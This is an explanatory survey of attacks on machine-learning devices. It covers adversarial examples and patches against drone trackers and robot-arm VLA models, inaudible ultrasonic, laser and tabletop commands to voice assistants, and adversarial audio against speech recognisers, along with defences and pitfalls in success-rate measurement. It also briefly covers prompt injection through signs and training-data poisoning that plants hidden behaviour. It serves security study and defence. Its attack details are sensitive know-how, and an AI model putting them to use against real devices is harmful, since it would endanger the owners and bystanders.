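# Attacks on the machine learning in drones, robots and voice assistants

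## How these devices turn signals into actions, and where an attacker can interfere

Drones that follow a person, robot arms that sort objects and speakers that obey spoken orders all depend on machine learning. Each uses a model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to many examples, to convert readings from a microphone, camera or motion sensor into something the device can act on. An attacker who can disturb that conversion can make the device do the wrong thing without breaking into it. Research on such attacks began with image classifiers and has since spread to machines that move. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 500 papers, stresses that an error in perception carries through to planning and then to movement.

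The usual robot design has three layers, which *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) calls perception, navigation and planning, and control. Perception turns raw sensor readings into facts such as the position of an obstacle. Planning turns those facts into waypoints, and control turns waypoints into motor commands. Real devices fit this scheme loosely, as three examples show.

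### A spoken order to a smart speaker

When someone asks a smart speaker to lock the front door, the microphone turns air pressure into a voltage and then into numbers. A small model on the device, the wake-word detector, runs all the time and checks only for the device's name. When it detects the name, the device passes the audio that follows to a speech recogniser, which often runs on the manufacturer's servers.

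*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps in a speech recogniser. Software picks out the parts of the audio that contain speech, removes high frequencies and cuts the rest into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. For each frame, it computes a short list of numbers that describe the frequencies human hearing relies on most. A neural network then gives every possible character a probability in each frame. One spoken sound lasts several frames, so the raw output may look like "llo-ockk", and a decoder searches for the most likely real word, in this case "lock". Some recognisers replace the hand-written steps with learned ones. The text then goes to a language model, or to a simpler program in older assistants, which works out the request and calls the function that locks the door.

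### A person followed by a drone

The user marks a person on the screen, and the drone stores that part of the image as a template. A neural network called a tracker then compares each new camera frame with the template (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, *FlyTrap*, 2025). The tracker proposes several boxes around the possible target, gives each a confidence score, and selects the one with the highest score.

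Most such drones infer the distance to the person from the box rather than measuring it. They can do this because an object's height in the image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance. The drone turns to keep the box centred, flies forward when the box shrinks and backs away when it grows. Below this tracking layer, a flight controller keeps the drone level. It relies on the inertial measurement unit (IMU), whose gyroscopes and accelerometers measure rotation and acceleration, and on a state estimator, which combines the sensor readings into one estimate of position, speed and orientation.

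The drone is vulnerable because it estimates distance from the height of the box. If something makes the box half as tall as it should be, the drone moves to half the intended distance from its target, even though its control software is working correctly.

### A task given to a robot arm

Newer robot arms can run on a single vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a task such as "put the red block in the bowl" and outputs movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe three parts of these models in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. A visual encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, one for each small region. A language model combines these with the words of the task and, in some systems, the arm's joint positions. An action decoder turns the result into commands for the joints and gripper. One network therefore handles perception, planning and much of control,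 without producing an intermediate list of obstacles or waypoints that an engineer could inspect.

Many of these models output a batch of future movements, called an action chunk, from a single image. The arm carries out the whole chunk before the model processes another image, so it cannot correct its movements during that short period.

### Five places to interfere

An attacker can interfere at the first stage, where a sensor picks up a physical signal. Ultrasound or laser light can make a microphone register speech that nobody spoke, and sound of the right pitch can make a gyroscope register a rotation that is not happening. An attacker can also target the learned model that processes the sensor's data, because a suitable pattern or noise can make the model produce a wrong output even when the sensor works perfectly.

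Attackers can target the instructions a device reads only if a language model processes them. The tracker described above doesn't read text, so a sign can't give the drone orders, but a robot arm with a language model may well act on one. Attackers can also interfere earlier, through the training data. Li, Yin and colleagues note that poisoning a small share of demonstrations can install hidden behaviour while leaving ordinary performance intact. Every model is also surrounded by conventional software, with its accounts, radio links and update servers, and an attacker who breaks in there doesn't need to deceive the model. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists default passwords and unencrypted connections among the weaknesses of this software.

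### The adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by calculation so that a learned model gives a wrong output. In its strict form the attacker looks for the smallest change *d* that produces a chosen result:

minimise ‖*d*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *d*) = *t*

Here *x* is the original input, *f* the model and *t* the output the attacker wants. ‖*d*‖ measures the size of the change, for instance the largest alteration to any one pixel. For a neural network this problem is too hard to solve exactly, so attackers solve a softer version, which Abdullah and colleagues trace to Szegedy and co-workers:

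minimise *ℓ*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *t*) + *c*·‖*d*‖

The term *ℓ* measures how far the model's output still is from *t*, and the constant *c* sets the penalty for a large change. Researchers call an attack that aims for a particular *t* targeted. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any error and pushes the output away from the correct answer instead.

Attackers search for a suitable input using gradients, which are also used to train the model. During training, a computer works out whether slightly increasing each of the model's internal weights would raise or lower the error, and by how much. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and training repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The attacker uses the same procedure but keeps the weights fixed and calculates slopes for the pixels or sound samples instead, so the properties that make a network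 easy to train also make it easy to attack. Each round moves the whole input slightly towards *t*, and the output often flips after some hundreds of rounds.

Tiny changes to an input can alter a neural network's output because the input contains so many values. Xing and colleagues point out that these networks often behave almost linearly, so changes that all push the output the same way add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values.

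An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that a camera picks up. The pattern can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but it must stay within the patch's area. It also has to work from many angles and in different light, so designers optimise it over a large set of simulated views at once.

Sensor spoofing makes a sensor, such as a gyroscope, produce a false reading, and the software may respond correctly to that reading. With an adversarial patch, the camera records the scene accurately but the model misinterprets it. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text, images or audio that a language model processes, and the model follows them instead of the user's. This requires neither a false sensor reading nor any calculation, and if the instructions are on a sign, a passer-by could read and understand them. The categories can overlap. For example, a projector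 that throws a calculated pattern into a camera lens spoofs the sensor and attacks the model at the same time.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe what the model does. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the internals.

The term "black-box" covers different levels of access to the target model. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested VLA models for driving in a setting where the attacker can submit inputs and read the outputs. With enough tries, the attacker can estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and recording how the output changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) defines a stricter setting in which the attacker has no access to the target and must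 build the adversarial example on a substitute model, without knowing whether it will also work on the target.

An attack transfers if it also works on models other than the one it was computed on. The more attacks transfer, the more a white-box result matters for a product whose model is secret. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues found that audio examples made with gradients almost never transferred, even between two copies of one recogniser that had the same design, data and random starting values. Robot models in 2026 look more exposed. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) computed patches on a substitute VLA model and tried them on 12 victim models, where tasks failed 63.68% of the time on average, compared with roughly 18 to 21% for earlier patches. The improvement came from disrupting a step that these models seem to share, locating their own arm in the image.

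An attacker's physical access to a device matters as much as their knowledge of its model. A sound file fed directly to the model arrives intact, whereas a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone all degrade the signal. An attack that works with files may therefore fail in a living room. White-box access is more realistic than it sounds, because, as Xie and colleagues argue, an attacker can buy the same drone and reverse-engineer its tracker.

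### From a wrong output to a wrong movement

A device works in a closed loop when its actions change what it senses next. For example, a drone that flies forward gets a new view, which may lead it to correct an earlier error or make that error worse. Tests on separate images don't measure this effect.

An attack can fool a car's object detector without changing how the car drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, reproduced published attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors. The most effective one made the detector miss the sign in 71.2% of cases. They then fed the measured detection rates into a complete simulated driving system at 25 to 35 miles per hour, and the car never ran the stop sign. The attacks worked mostly at distances where missing the sign didn't affect braking. At 30 miles per hour the car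 needed about 15 metres to brake, and under one attack the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. The software that tracks objects from frame to frame had therefore registered the sign before the car had to brake, and later misses made no difference.

The simulation dropped detections at random, frame by frame. Real misses may come in longer runs, which would be harder to compensate for, so the zero could make the car look somewhat safer than it is. When the same team designed attacks around the whole system, the violation rate rose by around 70%.

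Feedback can also help the attacker. Xie and colleagues printed patterns on umbrellas to shrink the tracker's bounding box. As the drone came closer, its camera resolved more of the pattern, which shrank the box further and brought the drone closer still. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports closed-loop results for three patch attacks on robot arms, across four sets of simulated tasks. Without a defence, the robot completed at most 7% of the tasks in any set.

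Whole-system tests used to be rare. Another survey titled *SoK* (2022) counted 63 works on the security of AI in self-driving cars and found that only 25.4% had tested effects on the vehicle's behaviour in any form. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still argued for closed-loop tests on real hardware.

### How to read a success rate

The attack success rate is the share of trials that meet the attacker's stated goal. Each study chooses both the trial and the goal.

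| Study | What counts as one trial | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, detector only | A video frame | The detector misses the stop sign | Up to 71.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, whole system | A simulated drive | The car passes the stop line | 0% |
| Xie and colleagues, single frames | A video frame | A small, confident box inside the umbrella, averaged over many thresholds | 53.6% on average |
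| Xie and colleagues, closed loop | One approach by the drone | The final distance is below a set limit | Up to 100% |
| Fu and colleagues | A robot task | The task fails | 63.68% on average |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues, single outputs | A scene, with several tries | Any one try changes the model's stated reasoning enough | Up to 89% |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues, closed loop | A simulated drive | The car strays for a sustained period, beyond its normal drift | Up to 72% |

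Ranking these percentages would be meaningless, because a 100% in the table can mean different things even within one study. In the closed-loop umbrella tests, an operator carried the drone by hand from starting points 6 to 12 metres away. One definition of success was ending within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, so the nearest starts met it before the attack began. The 0.5-metre limit for a crash was much harder to meet, and only the patterns designed for a progressive approach met it.

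The number of attempts matters just as much. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that if one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore scores 98% if the experimenter allows 392 attempts and counts any success. They also show that the judge can distort a comparison, with an example in which two systems with the same true success rate of 50% score 60% and 46% because a judge that is right 80% of the time makes different kinds of error on each.

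The result of a single experiment can be reported in several ways. If a robot completes 80% of its tasks normally and 20% under attack, its failure rate under attack is 80%, its success rate has fallen by 60 percentage points, and the relative drop is 75%. None of these figures means much without the normal success rate, which can itself be misleading. Li, Yin and colleagues report that scores above 90% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, often reflect memorised scenes. They add that most attack and defence studies use one freely available model, OpenVLA from 2024. A model that has memorised its scenes may fail when anything unfamiliar appears, so a fair test also needs an unoptimised patch for comparison. Fu and colleagues included one, a plain picture of a robot arm, and it did more damage than several of the optimised patches.

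## Voice commands that people nearby cannot hear

A voice assistant transcribes its microphone's signal, which doesn't always match the sound in the room. Since 2017 researchers have used ultrasound, vibrating tabletops and laser light to make microphones output ordinary speech signals while people nearby heard nothing. These attacks are sensor spoofing, unlike those that use audio computed to make the recogniser transcribe it incorrectly.

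### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

Ultrasound is sound above about 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. In the microphone system of a phone or smart speaker, sound bends a thin membrane, and the resulting voltage passes through an amplifier, a filter that removes frequencies above roughly 20 kHz, and a converter that turns the voltage into numbers. The membrane and amplifier distort strong ultrasound, which creates signals at audible frequencies before the filter. The filter removes the original ultrasound but lets these signals through.

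In an ideal microphone the output would be the input multiplied by a constant. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model a real one by adding a term in the square of the input:

output = *A*·*s*(*t*) + *B*·*s*(*t*)²

Here *s*(*t*) is the sound arriving at time *t*, and *A* and *B* are constants of the hardware. Suppose an attacker wants the device to record a single low tone. The attacker uses that tone to vary the strength of a much higher one, the carrier, just as an AM radio station does:

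*s*(*t*) = (1 + *m* cos *wt*) cos *ct*

The low tone has frequency *w* and the carrier has frequency *c*. The number *m*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the carrier varies. Squaring this gives (1 + *m* cos *wt*)² cos² *ct*. Because cos² *ct* equals ½ + ½ cos 2*ct*, the result splits into two parts. One lies around twice the carrier frequency, and the filter removes it. The other is

½(1 + *m* cos *wt*)² = ½ + *m*²/4 + *m* cos *wt* + (*m*²/4) cos 2*wt*

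The term *m* cos *wt* is the low tone the attacker wanted. The constants make no sound, and the last term is an overtone at twice that frequency, at most a quarter as strong as the tone.

Suppose the attacker puts a 1 kHz tone on a 30 kHz carrier. Multiplying out *s*(*t*) gives three pure tones, at 29, 30 and 31 kHz, all inaudible. Squaring a sum of tones creates new tones at the sums and differences of their frequencies. The sums lie between 58 and 62 kHz, and the filter removes them along with the original three. Among the differences, 31 − 30 and 30 − 29 both give 1 kHz, and 31 − 29 gives the 2 kHz overtone. The device therefore records a 1 kHz tone that the transmitted sound did not contain. Speech is a mixture of many tones, and the device recovers each one in the same way.

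The squared term also limits the range. If the ultrasound reaching the microphone is half as strong, the recovered voice is a quarter as strong. Sound pressure roughly halves with each doubling of distance, so a hidden command fades much faster than a spoken one.

### The first tests on assistants

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 types of device with seven speech recognisers, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. They put each device in front of an ultrasonic loudspeaker in a fairly quiet laboratory, with its microphone facing the speaker, and counted a command only if the device recognised every word. Inaudible commands made an iPhone start a video call, which would let a caller see and hear the surroundings. Others switched a phone to airplane mode and operated the navigation system of an Audi. The greatest working distances varied widely:

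| Device | Command, with the assistant already listening | Wake phrase |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 tablet | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | Not applicable |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Failed | 2 cm |

Most of this variation comes from the hardware, since the iPhones all ran Siri. Two iPhones of the same model gave similar results, so an attacker can practise on another phone of the same model as the target. If a phone checks the owner's voice, the attacker must also imitate it, at least for the wake phrase. Background noise weakened the attack considerably. An Apple Watch carried out "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, but only 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise.

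Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, used the same principle in a closed meeting room. An Android phone 3 metres away accepted all 50 of their attempts, and an Amazon Echo 2 metres away accepted 40 of 50. They attributed the Echo's shorter range to the plastic over its microphone. For both devices, supplying the loudspeaker with about 2.6 times as much power extended the range about 1.6 times. Range therefore grew roughly with the square root of power, and on that pattern an attacker needs four times the power to double the distance.

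### Why more power makes the attack audible

Loudspeakers distort strong ultrasound, as microphones do. When an attacker turns up the power, this distortion squares the signal, and the speaker plays the voice command aloud. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) confirmed this in *Inaudible Voice Commands* by asking five volunteers to stand at marked places in a building and record how loud the leaked command sounded. Earlier attacks used little power to stay quiet, which limited their range.

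They divided the signal among speakers so that no single speaker could recreate the command. In the example above, one speaker could play only the 30 kHz carrier while another played the tones at 29 and 31 kHz. The first speaker has nothing to mix with the carrier, and the second can produce the 2 kHz difference between its tones but not the 1 kHz tone. All three tones meet only at the microphone, which recovers the 1 kHz tone.

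With real speech, the second speaker would still leak the square of the voice, a garbled but audible sound. Roy and colleagues therefore cut the voice into narrow frequency bands and sent each band to different speakers. The frequencies within a narrow band are close together, so the differences between them are very low tones, which human ears are not sensitive to. They computed where to cut so that the combined leak stayed as far as possible below the threshold of hearing. The cuts lowered the leak from almost 5 decibels above that threshold to 5 to 10 decibels below it.

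An array of 61 small speakers controlled an Echo and two phones from about 25 feet (7.6 metres). This was close to the limit, as around half of the attempts to wake a device succeeded at 24 feet. Amplifier power limited the range, so better equipment might extend it. The attack worked across a large room and from outside a house with open windows, but not when the doors and windows were closed.

### Laser light in place of sound

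*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses a laser beam, which passes easily through a closed window. The attacker varies the beam's brightness to follow the waveform of a recorded command and points it at the small opening above the microphone. The microphone then outputs the command as if someone had spoken it. Because the output follows the brightness directly, the attack needs no ultrasonic carrier or squared term.

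To find out why microphones respond to light, the team opened one and aimed the laser at each part separately. The strongest signal came from the chip that reads the membrane's movement. Light creates a small current in such a chip, and the circuit processes it like a current produced by sound. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped that effect, but the microphone still responded when the beam hit the membrane. The team thinks this is because the light makes the membrane vibrate.

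The researchers tested 17 devices and counted a distance as successful only if the device recognised four different commands three times in a row. With a 5-milliwatt laser, the US limit for consumer laser pointers, a Google Home and an early Echo Plus responded from 110 metres, the full length of the corridor. With 60 milliwatts, every device responded, including most of the smart speakers at 50 metres, the full length of a shorter corridor. Phones were harder to attack. An iPhone XR responded from 10 metres and two Android phones from 5. The team also aimed a 5-milliwatt beam from a bell tower at a Google Home 75 metres away in another building, which accepted commands through a closed double-glazed window.

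The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone opening and must hold a small spot of light on it, so a curtain should stop the attack. The attack can also stop working abruptly as distance increases. A Google Home Mini accepted nearly every command at 20 metres and none at 27. The owner may notice the spot or the device's lights coming on. An infrared laser would hide the spot, but for safety reasons the team tried one only at about 30 centimetres.

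An intruder's options depended on the products connected to the assistant. Garage-door openers often required no confirmation. One smart lock required a PIN but did not limit wrong guesses, so a synthetic voice could try every four-digit code in 36 hours.

### Commands that travel through a table

Ultrasound in air also needs a fairly clear path, and ordinary objects on a desk can block it. *SurfingAttack* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by attaching a small ultrasonic source to the underside of a table. The vibrations spread along the tabletop to a phone lying on it, where the microphone recovers the command through the same squared term. Other objects on the table didn't prevent the attack.

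The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones and through metal, glass and fibreboard tables, three of the four types tested. Along a metal table it reached 30 feet (9 metres), the length of the longest table the team could obtain. A microphone hidden under the table let the attacker hear the assistant's replies and hold a conversation with it. The first command turned down the phone's volume so that its owner wouldn't notice the replies. The attacker could then have the phone read out a security code from a text message, or use it to call someone and speak in a synthetic copy of the owner's voice.

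Different frequencies travel through a tabletop at different speeds, which distorts these signals. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that compensates for this. Microphones locate the phone from the sound it makes when its owner puts it down. A learned model then distorts the command in advance so that the table should largely undo the distortion.

The attack was tested on six phones, and all six still responded: the iPhone 12 and 13, the Galaxy S6 and S24, the Pixel 3 and the Huawei Mate X6. The median success rate was above 89.8% for waking the assistant and above 82.8% for carrying out commands. The older SurfingAttack method had a median rate no higher than 74% for waking the assistant. Results were similar for phones from the same manufacturer, so nine years of new Samsung hardware, from the Galaxy S6 in 2015 to the S24 in 2024, had not removed the weakness. The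 tests didn't include phones released in 2025 or 2026, or any smart speakers. Giving an assistant a newer language model wouldn't by itself help, because the false speech enters at the microphone.

The ranges in these studies are hard to compare because the equipment, tables and definitions of success differed. In the SUAD tests, success fell to 50% at 158 centimetres on wood and 121 on steel. The same tests put SurfingAttack's range at only 49 centimetres on steel, although its designers had reported 9 metres on a metal table. Doubling the thickness of a wooden board from 10 to 20 millimetres cut SUAD's success rate from 84% to about 33%. SUAD's model was also trained on the same table materials used in the tests, so the attack might work less well on an unfamiliar table.

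### Attacks through ordinary loudspeakers

The methods above all require special equipment near the target or in view of it. In 2023, Xia, Chen and Xu showed in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* that the victim's own loudspeakers can play the commands, so an attacker can hide them in an app, a web page or a video.

Ordinary loudspeakers produce frequencies up to about 22 kHz, and most adults hear little above 16 kHz, which leaves about 6 kHz for a hidden signal. Normal amplitude modulation would take 12 kHz to carry the voice range these assistants need, because it puts one copy of the voice below the carrier and another above it. Xia and colleagues removed one copy. In the earlier example, this would mean keeping only the tones at 30 and 31 kHz, whose difference is still 1 kHz.

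The attack worked on 16 of 17 target devices when another device played the signal, and on 10 of 17 when the target played it through its own speaker. The second version is harder because assistants mute or turn down their speaker shortly after they detect the wake phrase, and the whole command has to finish before then. The team measured delays as short as 0.77 seconds, which was long enough for short commands such as "open the door".

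The attack's range depended on the loudspeaker and the target device. Attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time at up to 3 centimetres from one iPhone XR to another, 35 centimetres from a Samsung television to an iPhone XR, and 3.5 metres from the television to a first-generation Echo Dot.

Some young people can hear the frequencies this signal uses. MP3 compression discards much of the sound above 16 kHz, which stopped the attack on Siri, but Google Assistant and Alexa, which need a narrower range of frequencies, still responded. Loud noise in the same recording could also drown out the command, so an attacker would do better to put the command in a silent passage.

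### Stopping the signal before it becomes speech

A normal microphone filters out ultrasound too late, after the amplifier has created the audible copy. Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound from the start, and they cite the iPhone 6 Plus as an example that resists the attack well. Measurements by Xia and colleagues later explained why. The phone's amplifier boosts sound less, so its output stays proportional to the input up to 115 decibels, while the iPhone X starts to distort at 73 decibels.

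The low amplification that protects the iPhone 6 Plus also makes it less useful. When Xia and colleagues played a soft voice from 50 centimetres away, the phone woke in 10% of trials and never carried out the command, while the iPhone X succeeded every time. Low amplification is therefore a poor general solution, although a component that blocks only ultrasound wouldn't have this drawback.

Physical barriers have had mixed results. Cloth over the microphones of a Google Home Mini didn't block the laser. SciTechDaily reports that the SurfingAttack team suggests putting the phone on a tablecloth to protect it from attacks through furniture. Soft woven fabric transmits vibrations poorly.

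### Detecting what the squared term leaves behind

The squared term that recovers the command also adds sounds that a real voice wouldn't contain. Speech has many frequencies close together, and squaring produces sound at the differences between them, including below 50 Hz, where human voices have almost no energy. Roy and colleagues first tried to detect attacks by measuring the energy in that range, but fans and wind caused false alarms.

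They then checked whether the low rumble rose and fell in step with the voice. The rumble from an attack should do so because it is a by-product of the voice, while fan noise should not. They also looked for a lopsided waveform, since the square of the voice signal is never negative. An attacker could add noise to hide the rumble's rhythm, but that would raise the energy below 50 Hz. Across all the attacks they tried, including attempts to disguise the traces, 97% of the detector's alarms were correct and it caught 98% of attacks.

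That is strong evidence for a software check, partly because the team tried to defeat it. But they couldn't prove that no signal would get past it, and Xia and colleagues argue that specially built signals, such as their one-sided signal, can evade earlier checks of this kind.

The NUIT paper's detector relies on the recording containing both the original signal and its audible copy, because a NUIT signal lies mostly below the filter's 20 kHz limit. Software squares the part of the recording above 16 kHz and compares the result with the speech. It made no errors on 300 recordings, 200 of them attacks. All the recordings came from one model of phone with the source no more than 5 centimetres away, and the detector was tested in simulation, not in a real assistant. The method should fail against ultrasound high enough for the filter to remove, because the recording would not contain the original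 signal.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that labeled all 14 of its test samples correctly. Every sample was the phrase "Hey Siri" in a synthetic voice, and 14 samples are too few to establish a low error rate. A classifier with a 19% error rate would still get all 14 right in about one of every 20 such tests.

### Comparing microphones and jamming the attack

A device with several microphones can check for an attack by comparing the sound that reaches each one. Air absorbs ultrasound more than ordinary speech, so the strength of an ultrasonic signal should differ more between microphones a few centimetres apart. Roy and colleagues found that this difference reliably separated attacks from real voices, but they then defeated the check by sending two beams from opposite sides, which evened out the strength.

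Speaker-Sonar, a prototype that Lee and co-workers modelled on an Amazon Echo, emits an inaudible sound to locate the user and checks whether the voice comes from the same direction. It rejected remote voice attacks with an average accuracy of 95.5% within 2 metres. An attacker's loudspeaker directly in line with the user might still pass this check.

Comparing microphones could also help against lasers. Sugawara and colleagues aimed at only one microphone on each device, and every device accepted the command even though its other microphones received nothing similar. If a device required matching signals from its microphones, an attacker would have to hit several microphone openings at once.

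Detection may come too late if the assistant has already acted, so Liu and colleagues also tried to disrupt the command as it arrives. The phone's speaker continuously plays a faint pattern at around 18 kHz. When an ultrasonic attack reaches the microphone, its carrier mixes with this pattern and shifts the pattern down into the frequency range of speech, where it overlaps the hidden command. The pattern is an adversarial example designed to disrupt whatever command it overlaps. Without an attack, no carrier shifts the pattern, so normal speech comes through clearly.

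This defence blocked more than 98% of DolphinAttack, SurfingAttack and SUAD attempts from 50 centimetres away, and the phones still obeyed ordinary spoken commands. However, the speaker has to run all the time, and some children can hear 18 kHz. The pattern should also have no effect on laser attacks, which have no ultrasonic carrier for it to mix with.

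## Sounds that speech recognition mistakes for commands

Attackers can compute sounds, such as a burst of noise or a slightly altered pop song, that people hear as noise or music but a speech recogniser transcribes as a command. This can happen even when the device's microphone works perfectly.

### Noise that phones understood

A speech recogniser reduces each frame of audio to a short list of numbers, called features, that leaves out most of the sound. CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, reduces each frame of 410 samples to 13 numbers. Many different sounds produce the same 13 numbers, including some that are nothing like speech.

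In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) exploited this loss of detail to attack Google Now, the predecessor of Google Assistant, without knowing how its recogniser worked. They converted spoken commands into features and back into sound, which removed much of what human listeners rely on. They adjusted the conversion until phones recognised the commands but people seemed not to understand them. They then played the commands through a loudspeaker to an iPhone 6 and a Galaxy S4 about 3 metres away in a conference room with background noise, and paid online listeners to transcribe the same sounds.

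| Phrase | Phones, normal speech | Phones, distorted | Listeners, normal speech | Listeners, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The distorted "Call 911" failed because people understood it better than the phones did. The researchers had chosen it by ear, already knowing what it said. Each phone result comes from only 40 trials, and the phones stopped responding when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away.

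The team also attacked Sphinx, whose internals they knew. Sphinx can identify a speech sound from a few frames, while people expect the sound to last longer, so the team made each sound as short as Sphinx could recognise. Only one of 377 human transcriptions captured a command's meaning. Sphinx recognised a command in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away. The command took 32 hours to compute, and the team tested it in a quiet room with the loudspeaker they had used to compute it.

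Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) later made noise-like commands that were not tied to a particular recogniser or loudspeaker. The 2020 survey *SoK* reports that this attack succeeded on 12 systems from about 30 centimetres away, after around ten queries and a few seconds of computation.

### Changing the transcript of a recording

A burst of noise may make the device's owner suspicious. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, instead added a quiet sound to an ordinary recording, which changed its transcript to a phrase of their choice. They attacked DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source neural recogniser, with full knowledge of its internals.

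DeepSpeech's set of characters includes a blank, written here as "–", which means "no new character". To decode the output, the software merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks, so "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". Many sequences can reduce to the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of theirs. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4. The sequences "a a", "a –" and "– a" all reduce to "a", with probabilities of 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24, so the transcript "a" has a probability of 0.84.

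The attacker adjusts the sound to make a false phrase more probable, using the usual objective for adversarial examples with a loss suited to speech:

minimise ‖*d*‖² + *c*·*ℓ*(*x* + *d*, *t*), where *ℓ*(*x* + *d*, *t*) = −log *P*(*t* | *x* + *d*)

Here *x* is the recording, *d* the added sound and *t* the chosen phrase. The transcription loss *ℓ* is close to zero when the recogniser gives *t* a probability near one, and it grows as that probability falls. The term ‖*d*‖² penalises loudness, and *c* sets the weight of the loss relative to this penalty. Carlini and Wagner also capped the loudness of *d*. Each time they found a sound that worked, they lowered the cap and searched again, until they could find nothing quieter. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) describes a variant for DeepSpeech that drops the penalty and limits loudness only with a cap.

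Carlini and Wagner tried ten target phrases on each of 100 recordings and got an exact transcript of the phrase every time. On average the added sound peaked 31 decibels below the recording, at about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude, though some additions reached around a sixth. Making the recogniser transcribe classical music as speech took a louder addition, about a tenth of the music's amplitude on average. Making it transcribe nothing was easiest, so an attacker could also use this method to stop a device from responding to its owner.

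One step along the gradient is often enough to cause an error in image recognition. With DeepSpeech, one step could garble the transcript but could not produce a chosen phrase, because the feature extraction and the network's processing over many time steps make the output respond to the input in a highly nonlinear way. Producing a chosen phrase took thousands of small gradient steps.

All these successful attacks fed audio files directly to the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner's sounds no longer worked when they were played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

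### What a room does to the added sound

A loudspeaker cannot reproduce the sharp spikes that these calculations tend to create, and both the loudspeaker and the microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. The room then adds noise and echoes. An echo that travels 3.4 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, which is half a typical frame, so it mixes parts of the added sound that the attacker computed for different moments. Recognisers can still understand ordinary speech because they learn from a great deal of it and most speech sounds last for several frames, but the added sound depends on much more exact values.

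The microphone receives roughly

*h* ∗ (*x* + *d*) + *n*

where *n* is noise and *h* describes the equipment and the room. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here means adding up delayed and weakened copies of the sound. An attacker who does not know *h* can simulate many rooms and minimise the average transcription loss across them:

minimise ‖*d*‖² + *c* · average over *h* and *n* of *ℓ*(*h* ∗ (*x* + *d*) + *n*, *t*)

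A sound that works in many simulated rooms is more likely to work in an unfamiliar one, which is also why designers of adversarial patches average over simulated camera views. But the sound usually has to be louder. Carlini and Wagner had to make theirs about 10 decibels louder, roughly tripling the amplitude, just to withstand faint random noise in a file. Withstanding MP3 compression took an increase of about 15 decibels.

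The 2016 attack on Sphinx tested its sounds on real equipment instead of in a simulation. The computer played each candidate sound, recorded it and used the recording to correct the next attempt, which is partly why producing one command took 32 hours.

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs, which an attacker could spread through radio or YouTube. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser whose internals they knew. They altered the songs using a general model of loudspeaker and background noise, so that the songs would work on more than one loudspeaker. More than 200 altered songs worked 100% of the time as files and 96% when played through the air, at up to about 1.5 metres according to *SoK*. A song is also long enough to repeat a command several times, and only one repetition has to succeed.

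None of more than 200 listeners identified the commands in the songs, but this does not show that the songs sounded normal. A listener can notice that a song sounds wrong without making out any words.

### Hiding beneath louder sounds

A sound's decibel level is a poor predictor of whether people will notice it. The ear is more sensitive to some frequencies than others, and a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in frequency and time. MP3 compression uses this effect, called masking, to discard sounds that listeners are unlikely to notice.

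In 2019, Schönherr and colleagues and, separately, Qin and colleagues used masking to hide adversarial audio. The attacker works out how loud an added sound can be at each moment and frequency before a listener hears it over the recording. The calculation that produces the added sound then either keeps it below that threshold or penalises only the part above it. The added sound can be fairly strong beneath a loud note but must be almost silent during a pause.

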